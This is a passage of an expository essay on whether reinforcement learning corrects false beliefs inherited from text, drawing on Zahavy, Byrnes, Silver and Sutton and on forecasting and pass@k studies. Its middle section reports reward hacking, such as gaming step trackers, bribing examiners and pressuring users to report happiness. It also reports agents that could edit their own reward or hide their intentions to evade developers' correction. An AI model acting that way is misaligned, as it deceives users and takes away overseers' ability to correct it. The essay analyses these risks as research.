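His example is Einstein's theory of gravity. Newton's theory had almost no visible faults when Einstein began work on a replacement in 1907. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that the mass that resists a push equals the mass that gravity pulls on, which is why all objects fall at the same rate. The one known anomaly was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers had proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain it. A system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had very little error to reduce. If it had detected Mercury's drift, Zahavy suggests, it might have added a planet rather than revised the theory of space and time.

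Einstein instead imagined a physicist in a closed lift accelerating through empty space. When the physicist lets go of several objects, the floor reaches them all at the same moment, as if they had fallen on Earth. The physicist cannot tell from inside the lift whether this is acceleration or gravity. Einstein took the two to be the same thing, and spent most of the next eight years working out the mathematics that followed.

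Zahavy aims this argument at learning from text, but it also applies to learning from reward. In 1907, an agent rewarded for forecasting eclipses or landing artillery shells would have earned nearly the maximum reward using Newton's laws. It would have had no incentive to look for a better theory, and reward could not have favoured curved spacetime if the agent had never thought of it. Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, found a modest version of this limit in models that look for the shortest path on a map. The coverage of the training data determined the range of problems the models could solve, and RL made training more stable but didn't extend that range.

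Zahavy thinks the missing part is a physical simulation that an AI system can act in. He contrasts Google's Veo, which generates video to watch, with Genie, which generates scenes that respond to actions. To replay Einstein's thought experiment, a system would need to cut the lift's cable and see what happened. He also suspects that inventors need strong convictions about how the world ought to be, like Kepler's almost religious belief that the Sun belonged at the centre.

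### How much the elevator proves

Silver and Sutton would reply that RL can get new ideas from exploration, which means deliberately trying options that don't currently look best. AlphaGo Zero found new variations through chance and search, and kept those that led to wins. Silver and Sutton also say that AlphaProof learned to prove theorems in a way "quite different to human mathematicians". Zahavy answers that chess and mathematics have fixed rules, which is also true of Go. A program can explore within those rules forever without questioning them, while Einstein's achievement was to change the rules.

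Zahavy concedes that a language model given Einstein's assumptions in 1915 could plausibly have derived the final equations, and might have found the mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. He also thinks a model could have detected that Maxwell's theory of light conflicted with Newton's idea of time. The conflict could be found in published work, which weakens the claim that nothing would have pushed a system beyond Newton. A reward for resolving contradictions between theories might have pushed it, even though a reward for accurate forecasts would not have.

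The proposed remedy also has a gap. Newton's laws already predict everything that happens in the lift, so a perfect simulator built on them would show the objects meeting the floor together and nothing unexpected. Einstein added a new interpretation of a scene that physicists could already calculate. Zahavy treats this reinterpretation as a separate step after the simulation, and world models alone don't explain how a system would do it.

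"Structurally incapable" is therefore too strong a conclusion to draw from one historical case. Abduction is also hard to measure. *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) describes language models' ability to infer hidden explanations as "poorly understood" and introduces a new test for it. People also keep changing their examples of what AI can't do. Leslie, who finds Zahavy persuasive, observes in *Einstein, Churchill, and AI* (2026) that people used to say AI couldn't reason, and that sceptics changed what they meant by reasoning once it solved mathematics problems that had defeated experts for decades. Zahavy can classify those proofs as deduction, but finding a difficult proof often involves inventing a concept that nobody had thought to use.

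For inherited bias, the argument matters most where everyone holds the same false belief and no one has imagined the alternative. This is rare outside fundamental science. Medical myths usually circulate alongside their refutations, and the alternative to an employer's prejudice against certain names is obvious: call those applicants back. In such cases a model has already learned the better idea from its training text, and reward only needs to favour it, provided that someone has chosen the right thing to reward.

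### Someone has to choose the measure

Even when a system learns from accurate measurements, the people who choose what to reward can introduce a false belief. Suppose a fitness assistant is rewarded for reducing the user's body mass index, which is weight divided by the square of height. The index counts muscle and fat alike, so the assistant would learn to discourage weightlifting for some people whose health would benefit from it. The false belief that a lower index means better health would have entered through the choice of reward, even if the assistant had never been trained on any text about dieting.

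Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has made the most detailed criticism of how Silver and Sutton would choose rewards. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he agrees that the most powerful future systems will learn mainly by RL, but strongly disagrees that Silver and Sutton know how to make such systems do what people want.

His first concern is reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward by exploiting a gap between the measure and the goal. An agent rewarded for the steps on a user's tracker could strap the tracker to a paint-shaking machine, and one rewarded for a student's Spanish results could bribe the examiner. Adding the user's happiness to the reward doesn't solve the problem, because the agent could then pressure the user into reporting happiness.

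The second concern is that an agent may not pursue its reward at all. It plans using a learned estimate of how good each outcome would be. Training makes this estimate match the reward in familiar situations, but the two can differ in new ones. Byrnes gives the example of a person who refuses an addictive drug because their learned judgement is against taking it, even though the drug would be intensely rewarding. Some people with an addiction take medicines that block the drug's pleasure, which in effect edits their own reward. This is admirable in a person, but a designer who relied on reward to control an AI system would be alarmed if the system did the same.

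Byrnes also thinks today's chatbots are mostly decent because they learn from text to imitate people, and most people are mostly decent. An agent trained on signals such as heart rates and exam results would not start with that decency, and he expects it to cooperate only while doing so benefits it. If he is right, a system trained without human data would lack people's ordinary kindness as well as their prejudices.

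### Can people fix a bad reward in time?

Silver and Sutton's two-level scheme is meant to deal with such failures by gradually adjusting the reward according to users' reports of satisfaction. Byrnes pictures it as a machine that adjusts the weights on a hundred measurements, such as body mass index, company profits and Facebook likes, in response to a user pressing a "good" or "bad" button. He thinks every setting would produce a dangerous agent, so a clever way of choosing among them would not help.

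The earlier notation makes the point precisely. Let *W*(θ) be how well policy θ really serves people, as opposed to *U*, the satisfaction they report. If the scheme settles on reward function φ̂, then

$$W\big(\theta^{*}(\hat\phi)\big) \;\le\; \max_{\phi}\, W\big(\theta^{*}(\phi)\big)$$

The scheme can do no better than the best reward function available to it, and may do much worse because it selects for *U*, which an agent can raise by flattering or frightening its users.

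Whether every available reward function is bad depends on how capable the agent is. A weak assistant rewarded for steps and sleep will suggest something harmless, such as an evening walk. Byrnes's examples of coercion require an agent that can plan far ahead and find strategies its designers missed. He also admits that his picture of the scheme rests on "a big 'if'", since Silver and Sutton describe it only briefly. Their neural network would also take in the agent's conversations with the user, which allows for many more than a hundred weights. Byrnes replies that the agent would still hack a learned reward function, but in a different way.

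Silver and Sutton claim that people can often correct a bad reward "incrementally", by trial and error. They compare this with how people set goals for one another. For example, a manager who notices staff gaming a sales target changes the target. Silver was more tentative in a podcast interview that Byrnes quotes. He said the approach would need an enormous amount of research and that "we're not there yet".

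Byrnes accepts that this process works today. Developers train an agent, watch it misbehave, switch it off, change the reward and try again, and he expects this cycle to keep producing impressive and profitable systems for some time. He thinks it fails once an agent plans well enough to foresee the correction. The agent would then treat its developers' intervention as another obstacle, and might hide its intentions until they could no longer stop it. *Experience Is More Than Reward* warns that even without such a capable agent, misleading feedback can push an adjustable reward further from its intended goal.

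A reader of Byrnes's post suggested, more hopefully, that developers might have to solve reward hacking before they could build anything very powerful, because an agent that constantly games its rewards would be bad at its real job. Byrnes answered that developers could withhold the reward until they were sure of the result. If the task is to earn money, they can wait until the money is in the bank. He thinks this would work for commercial tasks but fail for research on AI safety, where people have a long record of believing bad arguments.

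The same distinction applies to inherited bias. Delayed reward can correct an error if the person giving the reward eventually notices the harm it does, but may reinforce the error if that person shares it and never notices the harm. For example, a user who believes that sweating removes toxins could reward an assistant that recommends saunas for this purpose and mark down one that explains the role of the kidneys.

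### What the two sides could test

Some of these disagreements depend on predictions about agents that nobody has built, but researchers can investigate others now. The most basic of these is whether a model rewarded for good results acquires more accurate beliefs or only learns which actions are rewarded. Silver and Sutton's argument requires the model to acquire more accurate beliefs, at least most of the time.

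They also need RL to reach correct answers that the original model would almost never have given. If Zahavy is right, RL will mostly choose among answers already within the model's range, at least when an answer requires new principles. This is hard to test because researchers must know what was in the model's training data. *The Refutability Gap* (2026) warns that they usually can't search a commercial model's training data, so they can't tell a discovery from a partly memorized article. Developers also seldom report failed attempts, which makes the successes look more typical than they are. One way around the first problem is to test models trained only on text from before a given date.

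Text records the results of choices made by millions of people who disagreed with one another. An agent that learns only from its own choices may observe a much narrower part of the world, and researchers can measure whether its errors persist under those conditions.

The dispute over rewards is about how often a convenient measure differs from what people want, and whether people notice in time to change it. Byrnes and Silver could agree about every present-day case and still disagree about far more capable agents. But researchers can use present-day cases to learn whether users' feedback corrects a reward or adds the users' own mistakes to it.

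## Does rewarding results make beliefs more accurate?

A reward for acting well tests only the beliefs that change the action, so a house builder could go on assuming that the Earth is flat. A wrong estimate of a probability can go untested for the same reason. Suppose an old saying about the full moon leads a fruit grower to put the chance of frost at 70% on nights when it is really 30%. Lighting heaters saves the whole crop, so the grower lights them whenever the chance of frost is higher than the cost of heating as a share of the crop's value. With either estimate, the grower would light the heaters if heating cost 20% of the crop's value and leave them off if it cost 80%. The wrong estimate leads to a worse decision only when the cost is between 30% and 70%. At a cost of 50%, for instance, the grower spends half the crop's value to prevent an average loss of 30%.

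Rewarding a single task can therefore leave a false belief uncorrected. Rewarding many different tasks should help more, and there is now some mathematical research on how much more.

### What success at many tasks requires

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must contain an accurate model of its environment. This model estimates how likely each next situation is, given the current situation and the agent's action. The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of situations, that the agent can always see which one it is in, and that the rules never change.

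The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices alone. Imagine a button that sometimes turns on a light, and an agent that will press it 100 times. The agent can choose between two goals, for the light to come on at most *k* times or for it to come on more than *k* times. A capable agent picks whichever is likelier. If its choice switches when *k* reaches about 30, the agent is behaving as though the light comes on 30% of the time. Repeating this for every situation and action yields a complete model, and its error obeys

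$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Here *P* is the true probability of some change in the environment, and *P̂* is the probability recovered from the agent's choices. The number *n* is the length of the longest chain of sub-goals the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate, meaning how far its chance of success may fall short of the best possible agent's. If δ is 10% and the true probability is one half, an agent that can handle chains of 11 sub-goals could be wrong by up to 24 percentage points, and one that can handle chains of 101 could be wrong by up to 7.5.

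The limit is less useful for rare events. With the same shortfall and 101 sub-goals, the limit on the error for an event that happens one time in a hundred is about 1.5 percentage points. This is more than the event's probability, so a very capable agent could treat the event as impossible. If the training text denies that a medicine has a rare side effect, the agent could succeed at most tasks without learning about it.

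Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent doesn't need a world model if all its goals end after a single action. Even if such an agent is perfect, its choices may contain no information about the probabilities. A chatbot rewarded for one pleasing reply at a time is closer to this case than a health assistant that has to plan a year of exercise.

The guarantee requires competence at every goal in a large set, which no real agent has. Richens and colleagues therefore trained agents in a random artificial world with 20 situations and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the recovered models were still accurate on average. They became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at about the rate in the formula. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theory with proofs for less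 general agents and for environments that the agent can only partly see.

This gives Silver and Sutton's third claim, that reward changes beliefs, a firmer basis than an analogy with the history of science. But the theorem derives a model from an agent that already succeeds. It doesn't show that RL will produce such an agent from a language model with false beliefs. Richens and colleagues also point out that they proved only that the model is present in the agent's choices, not that the agent plans with it or, in any deeper sense, knows it. A language model might give good advice about frost and still repeat the saying about the moon when asked.

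### Causes as well as patterns

A model can predict well and still be wrong about causes. In many surveys, moderate drinkers are healthier than people who don't drink, partly because some people give up alcohol after falling ill. A model trained on claims that moderate drinking protects the heart could use this pattern to forecast quite well who will fall ill. If a campaign then persuaded many healthy people to stop drinking, the forecasts would get worse, because the non-drinkers would include more healthy people.

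Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent able to cope with a large enough variety of changes to its setting must have learned an approximate causal model. The better it copes, the smaller the errors in that model, though weak causes may still go undetected. The proof doesn't cover an agent trained in one unchanging setting, however much reward it collects there.

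This theorem applies to tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment that determines its payoff, such as forecasting the weather. It doesn't apply to advising a patient, because the advice changes what the patient does. The result therefore fits a forecaster better than the health assistant that Silver and Sutton describe.

### When a useful fiction beats the truth

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman holds that evolution gave us senses that work like a computer desktop, whose icons help us to act but look nothing like what goes on inside the machine. If he is right, training by reward might also produce useful fictions rather than accurate beliefs, because, like natural selection, it favours whatever succeeds.

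*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Stephens, Hoffman and colleagues, 2017) supports this view with a theorem about two strategies for choosing a territory. An animal using the "truth" strategy works out the most likely state of each territory and picks the territory whose most likely state is best. An animal using the "fitness-only" strategy works out the average payoff of each territory and picks the one with the highest average.

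Suppose one territory has a 40% chance of an ideal water supply, worth 10 points, and a 30% chance each of drought and flood, both worth nothing. A second territory is certain to have a modest supply, worth 6 points. An agent using the truth strategy believes the first territory is ideal and chooses it, earning 4 points on average. An agent using the fitness-only strategy chooses the second and earns 6.

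The example is weaker evidence against accurate beliefs than the names of the strategies suggest. The fitness-only animal needs to know the chances of drought and flood to calculate its average payoff. Both animals have the same information, but the losing one discards some of it by settling on a single best guess. This is a reason for an AI system to keep track of uncertainty, which is what it means to have accurate beliefs about an uncertain world.

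A stronger version of Hoffman's argument concerns what an animal can perceive at all. For example, a frog's eggs might hatch only in moderately salty water. If the frog could perceive only two kinds of pool, it would be most useful to perceive them as "good for eggs" and "bad for eggs". Very fresh and very salty pools would then look identical to the frog, even though they are opposites in saltiness.

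Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, reply that a frog also needs food, and if the best fly larvae live in fresh water, a frog that cannot tell fresh pools from salty ones will go hungry. They simulated evolution to test this. Each of 1,000 artificial animals saw eleven levels of a resource in only two colours, chose among them 100 times, and left offspring in proportion to its total payoff. An animal could change which colour it preferred from task to task, but not which levels it saw in which colour. Berke and colleagues counted its perception as accurate if the colours preserved the order of the levels, with all the low ones in one colour and all the high ones in the other.

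Accurate perception became the most common kind in only 8% of simulations with a single task and 12% with five. It took about 200 tasks for it to become the most common kind in most simulations, and with 2,000 tasks it did so in 97%. The simulated world was extremely simple, so we can't use these numbers to estimate how many tasks an AI system would need. But the slow rise between one task and 200 suggests that a handful of rewards might not be enough.

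Berke and colleagues' conclusion also depends on the animal seeing the world the same way whatever its goal. But a language model can answer as an astrologer in one conversation and as an astronomer in the next, so rewarding accurate answers in one setting may leave false beliefs active in others.

Dalla Riva's *Between Interface and Truth* turns the reply into a general theory that covers both results. A fixed representation that serves many tasks should keep exactly the distinctions that affect performance on some of them, and it can drop the rest without doing worse. When capacity is limited, distinctions that matter for frequent or important tasks take priority. The theory fits both the fruit grower and the frog. Reward pushes beliefs towards the truth where the tasks require it, so a false belief or a prejudice can survive indefinitely if it doesn't hurt performance on any rewarded task.

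### Rewarding the belief itself

Training can reward the accuracy of a belief directly, regardless of which actions the belief affects. The system states the belief as a probability, waits for the outcome, and receives a reward based on how close the probability was. Forecasting researchers commonly use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better, so the reward is the negative of the score.

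Let *q* be the forecast, *y* the outcome and *p* the true probability. With probability *p* the event happens and the loss is (*q* − 1)². Otherwise the loss is *q*². On average the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q-y)^2\big] \;=\; p\,(q-1)^2 + (1-p)\,q^2 \;=\; (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term comes from chance and doesn't depend on the forecast. The other term is the squared error of the belief, and it is zero only when the forecast equals the true probability. On the grower's cold nights the true probability is 0.3, so the inherited belief of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.16 + 0.21 = 0.37. A forecaster who says 0.3 has an average loss of 0.21. This difference exists whatever the heaters cost, even when both beliefs lead to the same action.

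The Brier score is closely related to the average loss across many ordinary decisions. If the heaters were equally likely to cost anything from nothing to the full value of the crop, the mistaken belief would waste an average of 8% of the crop's value. That is half the extra Brier loss of 0.16, and the same relation holds for any belief and any true probability. One forecasting reward can therefore replace separate rewards for decisions at every possible cost.

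The reward is also a measure of prediction error, and developers could train a system to reduce that error without RL, as they do with weather models. They use RL because a language model usually writes out its reasoning before it gives a number, and nobody has a set of correct reasoning examples for it to imitate.

### Learning from betting markets

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a language model in this way. They used a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, and 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The questions covered things like football results, product launches and the next day's temperature in London. For each one, the procedure was:

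1. Pick a random date while betting was open, and collect news headlines from before that date.
2. Have the model read the question and the headlines, write out its reasoning and give a probability.
3. Reward the model with the negative Brier score once the outcome is available.
4. Move on to the next question in order of time, and never repeat one.

Repeating questions during training caused severe overfitting, because the model effectively memorised the outcomes. Turtel and colleagues then tested the model on 1,265 questions, all with forecast dates after the last training question had been settled. They measured calibration error by sorting the forecasts into ten equal groups and comparing the average forecast in each group with how often the events happened.

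| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The 14-billion-parameter model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| The same model after training | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1, a much larger model | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket's betting price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about two-fifths of the gap in accuracy between the model and the market. Turtel and colleagues reached 0.190 partly by adding 100,000 questions that a language model had generated from sources such as news articles, and by combining seven forecasts for each test question. Training on the 10,000 Polymarket questions alone lowered the score to 0.199.

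The market was still more accurate, but the trained model's forecasts sometimes contained information that the market price lacked. In a simulation that bet one share on every test question, its forecasts made a profit of $52. OpenAI's o1 made $39 without this training, so RL can account for only part of the profit.

These results are mainly about errors of judgement. The trained model became more accurate and less overconfident on questions about the news, but few of those questions involve popular myths. Turtel and colleagues didn't test whether reinforcement learning removed a specific false belief found in the training text, and they didn't measure social prejudice.

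### How a routine step created overconfidence

Some of the training runs made the model's judgement worse. The cause was one step in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular RL method for language models. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and subtracts their average reward, much like the baseline in the basic RL update. It then divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards, a measure of how widely they vary. This division stabilises training, but it also removes the difference between a small mistake and a disastrous one.

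Suppose an event has a true probability of 90%, and the model's sampled forecasts are half 90% and half 100%. When the event happens, the bolder forecast scores better by 0.01, and when it doesn't, the bolder forecast scores worse by 0.19. The rare large penalty outweighs the frequent small gains, as it should:

| | Event happens (90% of the time) | Event doesn't happen (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
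| Advantage of saying 100%, before dividing | +0.01 | −0.19 | −0.01 |
| Advantage of saying 100%, after dividing | +2 | −2 | +1.6 |

After the division, every win and loss counts equally. The forecast of 100% wins nine times out of ten, so training pushes the model towards it. On the grower's nights, the same step would push the forecast down from 70%, past the correct 30% and towards zero, replacing the model's inherited overestimate with an underestimate.

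Turtel and colleagues saw this happen. With the division, 39.3% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. In one case the model reasoned that "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1". Without the division, only 7.9% of the forecasts were that extreme, but some of the model's reasoning switched between English and Chinese or became gibberish. Turtel and colleagues had to add penalties for nonsense before they could train on the larger set of questions.

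Both versions used the same reward, which was highest on average when the model gave the true probability. The model's calibration improved or worsened depending on how the algorithm turned that reward into an update.

### Different forecasts from the same news

In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (March 2026), the forecasting company Mantic reported a similar improvement in a larger model. Mantic trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on roughly 10,000 questions about whether an event would happen by a given date. The reward was again the Brier score, without the division. Before each forecast, other AI agents searched for relevant information and summarised it.

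The test used questions from a 2025 tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The score is based on the logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, with 0 for always answering 50% and 100 for perfect foresight. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models in the comparison, such as Gemini 3 Pro. This means the typical probability it gave the true outcome rose from about 65% to 69%. The training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, a period that includes the tournament, so some knowledge of those months may have leaked into the model.

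Thinking Machines' later recipe, *Forecasting with RL*, avoids that overlap by training models on events that closed before 20 October 2025 and testing them on events that first appeared on or after that date. The models received news but no betting prices. Qwen3.8-27B improved its Brier score from 0.200 to 0.171, and GLM-5.3 from 0.205 to 0.153. Predicting the training set's average frequency for every question would have scored 0.229. The test had only 256 questions and the scores fluctuated during training, but both models finished well ahead of where they started.

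Mantic also found that training changed what the model contributed to a combined forecast. The best combination of five forecasts included two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made such similar predictions that combining them helped little. Adding the trained model helped more because it was about as accurate but often gave different probabilities.

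Averaging forecasts does not remove errors that models inherit from the same text. A forecast improves a group's average only if its errors differ at least partly from the others'. The trained model improved the average, so it did not simply reproduce the others' errors.

But Mantic measured how far the models' predictions differed, not whether training had corrected a shared mistake. The differences could also come from the particular base model, or from what it learned about one type of question. A direct test would take questions that every model gets wrong in the same direction for a known reason, and check whether training on outcomes corrects the error.

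The evidence available to the model seems to matter at least as much as the reward. Without Mantic's research and forecasting tools, training added only 3 points to the model's score instead of 7, and the trained model never reached the score the untrained model got with them.

Some evidence suggests that forecasting practice also improves a model's other beliefs. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* describes a model with 8 billion parameters, trained by RL on questions generated from daily news, with no answer choices provided. After training, the model forecast about as well as gpt-oss-120b. It also gave fewer made-up answers on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions unrelated to forecasting. This is encouraging, but a model can make up fewer answers by answering "I don't know" more often. That reflects better judgement of its own knowledge, but may not correct its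 false beliefs.

### When single outcomes mislead

A true belief earns more reward on average, but a single outcome can favour a false one. Frost comes on 30% of the grower's nights, and on each of those nights the mistaken forecast of 70% scores better than the correct forecast of 30%. The mistaken forecast has the higher total score about 16% of the time over five nights, and about 2% of the time over twenty.

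In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a model to estimate each team's chance of winning during American football games. Rewarding it on single outcomes made its calibration worse. They attribute this both to the noise and to the updates, which corrupted the model's written reasoning. The gibberish in Turtel and colleagues' runs looks like the same problem.

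Singh and colleagues replaced the single outcome with the share of past games that teams had won from the same situation. In the grower's case, the reward would compare each forecast with a recorded frost rate of 30%. The correct forecast would lose nothing, and the mistaken one would lose 0.16 every time. The researchers also stopped the updates from changing the reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter model then matched the betting market's calibration.

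This works for football because teams have been in similar positions thousands of times. No comparable record exists for most elections or wars, or for an untried treatment. Where a good record exists, a language model may be unnecessary, since a simple table of past results got the same Brier score as Singh and colleagues' model.

A betting price is another way to reduce noise, since it combines many people's information into a probability. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained a model with just 1.5 billion parameters whose forecasts matched the market's more closely than those of Anthropic's older Claude Sonnet 3.5. However, this measure cannot detect whether the model corrected an error the bettors shared, because abandoning their false belief would lower its score.

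### AI forecasters and the best humans

By late 2026 the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as the best people. Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, but Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that their lead was only 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from luck. Individual professionals still took the top four places.

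Other comparisons have had similar results. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically tied with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on an extrapolation. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that a bot was leading the summer's Metaculus Cup in August, with AI agents in five of the top ten places. A year earlier, he had doubted that language models could compete with the best humans, though he has since worked with an AI forecasting company.

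Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, suspects in *Not So Fast* that some of these systems are copying market prices. It cites an earlier finding by the Forecasting Research Institute that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated almost perfectly (0.994) with the market prices it had been shown. A system that copies the market also copies any false beliefs the bettors share. This objection doesn't apply to the models in *Forecasting with RL*, which improved without seeing any prices, but it may apply to some of the top-ranked systems.

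Matching the best humans also doesn't prove that AI systems reached that level because they were rewarded for outcomes. Many of the leading systems add careful research to ordinary language models and combine several forecasts. Mantic's entry beat most of the professionals in a Metaculus tournament in autumn 2025, before the company had trained any model on outcomes. The training experiments are better evidence about reward because they compare the same model before and after training.

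All these rankings use questions that eventually get an answer. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions among the things that nobody has yet shown AI can do well, such as how a Democratic victory in the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Answering requires one forecast for if the Democrats win and another for if they lose. Only one of those will happen, so nobody can ever score the other forecast. Beliefs about causes often take this form, including the belief that a treatment works or that a rejected applicant would have done the job badly.

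## Can reinforcement learning reach answers the training text made unlikely?

A forecaster can correct a false belief gradually. If it says 70% when the true probability is 30%, each step towards 30% earns slightly more reward on average. Many questions don't allow gradual correction. A model that names the cause of an illness is either right or wrong, and RL can reward the right answer only after the model gives it. If the training text made that answer very unlikely, the model may almost never give it.

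### Why rare answers are hard to learn

Suppose a question has one right answer, worth a reward of 1, and one wrong answer, worth 0. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives the right one. In the simplest case, a single parameter θ controls this probability through the log-odds, θ = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The average reward is then just *p*, and the basic policy-gradient update changes θ on average by

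$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta] \;=\; \alpha\,\frac{dp}{d\theta} \;=\; \alpha\,p(1-p)$$

where α is the step size. The factor *p* reflects how often the model produces the right answer, and 1 − *p* reflects how much it still has to learn. The learning signal is therefore strongest when the model is right half the time:

| Chance of the right answer | Learning signal, *p*(1 − *p*) | Chance that eight samples include it |
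|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 99.6% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 57% |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.8% |

When the model has a 0.1% chance of giving the answer, the training signal is about 250 times weaker than when it has a 50% chance. If the steps are small, raising the chance from 0.1% to 50% takes about 76 times as many updates as raising it from 10% to 50%. Nearly nine-tenths of the updates between 0.1% and 50% are needed to reach 1%.

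The last column matters because GRPO and similar methods compare each answer's score with the average of its group. If all eight answers are wrong, their scores all equal the average and the model learns nothing. The same happens if all eight are right. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance that a group of *N* answers is all right or all wrong as *p*<sup>*N*</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. When *p* is 0.1% and *N* is eight, that chance is 99.2%. GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives a rare success more weight, but this only narrows the gap from about 250 times to about 175.

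The difficulty comes from on-policy sampling, which means the model learns only from answers it has just generated. If the model instead imitated a right answer it was shown, the average push on θ would be 1 − *p*, or 0.999 for the rarest answer in the table. So the push from imitation is largest for rare answers, where the push from RL is close to zero.

On-policy sampling can also make rare answers rarer. Suppose a model solves a problem by a common method 20% of the time and by an unusual one 0.1% of the time. Both methods earn the same reward, but training reinforces the common one 200 times as often, so it can eventually displace the unusual one.

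The KL penalty adds to the problem, because the rarer the right answer was in the starting model, the weaker the penalty must be for the reward to overcome it. When the odds against the answer are a million to 1, the same reward can overcome a penalty only half as strong as when they are 1,000 to 1.

With many inherited biases, the better answer is still common enough for RL to reward. A model that discriminates against some job applicants, for example, still calls many of them back. Rarity is mainly a problem for false beliefs that nearly every writer shares. Even then, the two-answer calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because a real model uses the same parameters for many questions. If it learns to check its arithmetic on easy problems, its chances of solving hard ones may rise before it has solved any of them.

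### Does RL only sharpen the base model?

Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches language models to solve new problems or only makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally. They usually measure this with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. For a problem that the model solves with probability *p* on each attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k \;=\; 1-(1-p)^k$$

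A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a pass@256 of 23% and a pass@1,024 of 64%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested models from the Qwen and Llama families on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems before and after RL with verifiable rewards. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts.

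This can happen when RL improves some problems at the expense of others. For example, a base model might solve one problem on 20% of attempts and another on 1%. If RL raises the first to 90% and reduces the second to zero, average pass@1 rises from 10.5% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%. In one of Yue and colleagues' training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

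A model given hundreds of attempts might guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in one test. The base model answered 25 of these problems correctly and produced at least one valid derivation for 24 of them. The RL-trained model also answered 25 correctly and produced at least one valid derivation for 23. Lucky guesses therefore explain little of the result. The base model also gave high probability to solutions written by the RL-trained model, but the researchers checked this on only two problems.

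Training on reasoning written by a stronger model raised the whole pass@*k* curve, as we would expect if imitation is better than reinforcement learning at teaching rare answers. A very weak KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. This is surprising because we might expect a penalty for moving away from the base model to preserve its rarer solutions.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current RL methods keep a model within the limits of its base model. Within those limits, RL can still correct some inherited biases. If a model repeats a myth 99 times in 100 and gives the truth once, RL can make the true answer more common, provided that the reward favours the truth. But this won't help if the base model essentially never gives the true answer.

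### What longer training changes

Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia reached a more optimistic conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a varied set of tasks, and periodically reset the reference model for the KL penalty. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt. It tended to improve most on tasks where the starting model had been weakest.

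More recent work suggests that both sides are partly right. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through standard RL training. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, including some from a test outside the training set. But as training continued, more problems went from solvable to unsolvable, which hid the gains in the overall pass@256. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), standard GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems that the base model could solve and gained 5.4% that it couldn't.

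Some of these gains and losses may be due to chance. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it will fail all 256 attempts about 77% of the time, so a "newly solvable" problem may have been solvable all along. But *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* also found that restricting the updates to the hardest problems raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests, which chance wouldn't explain.

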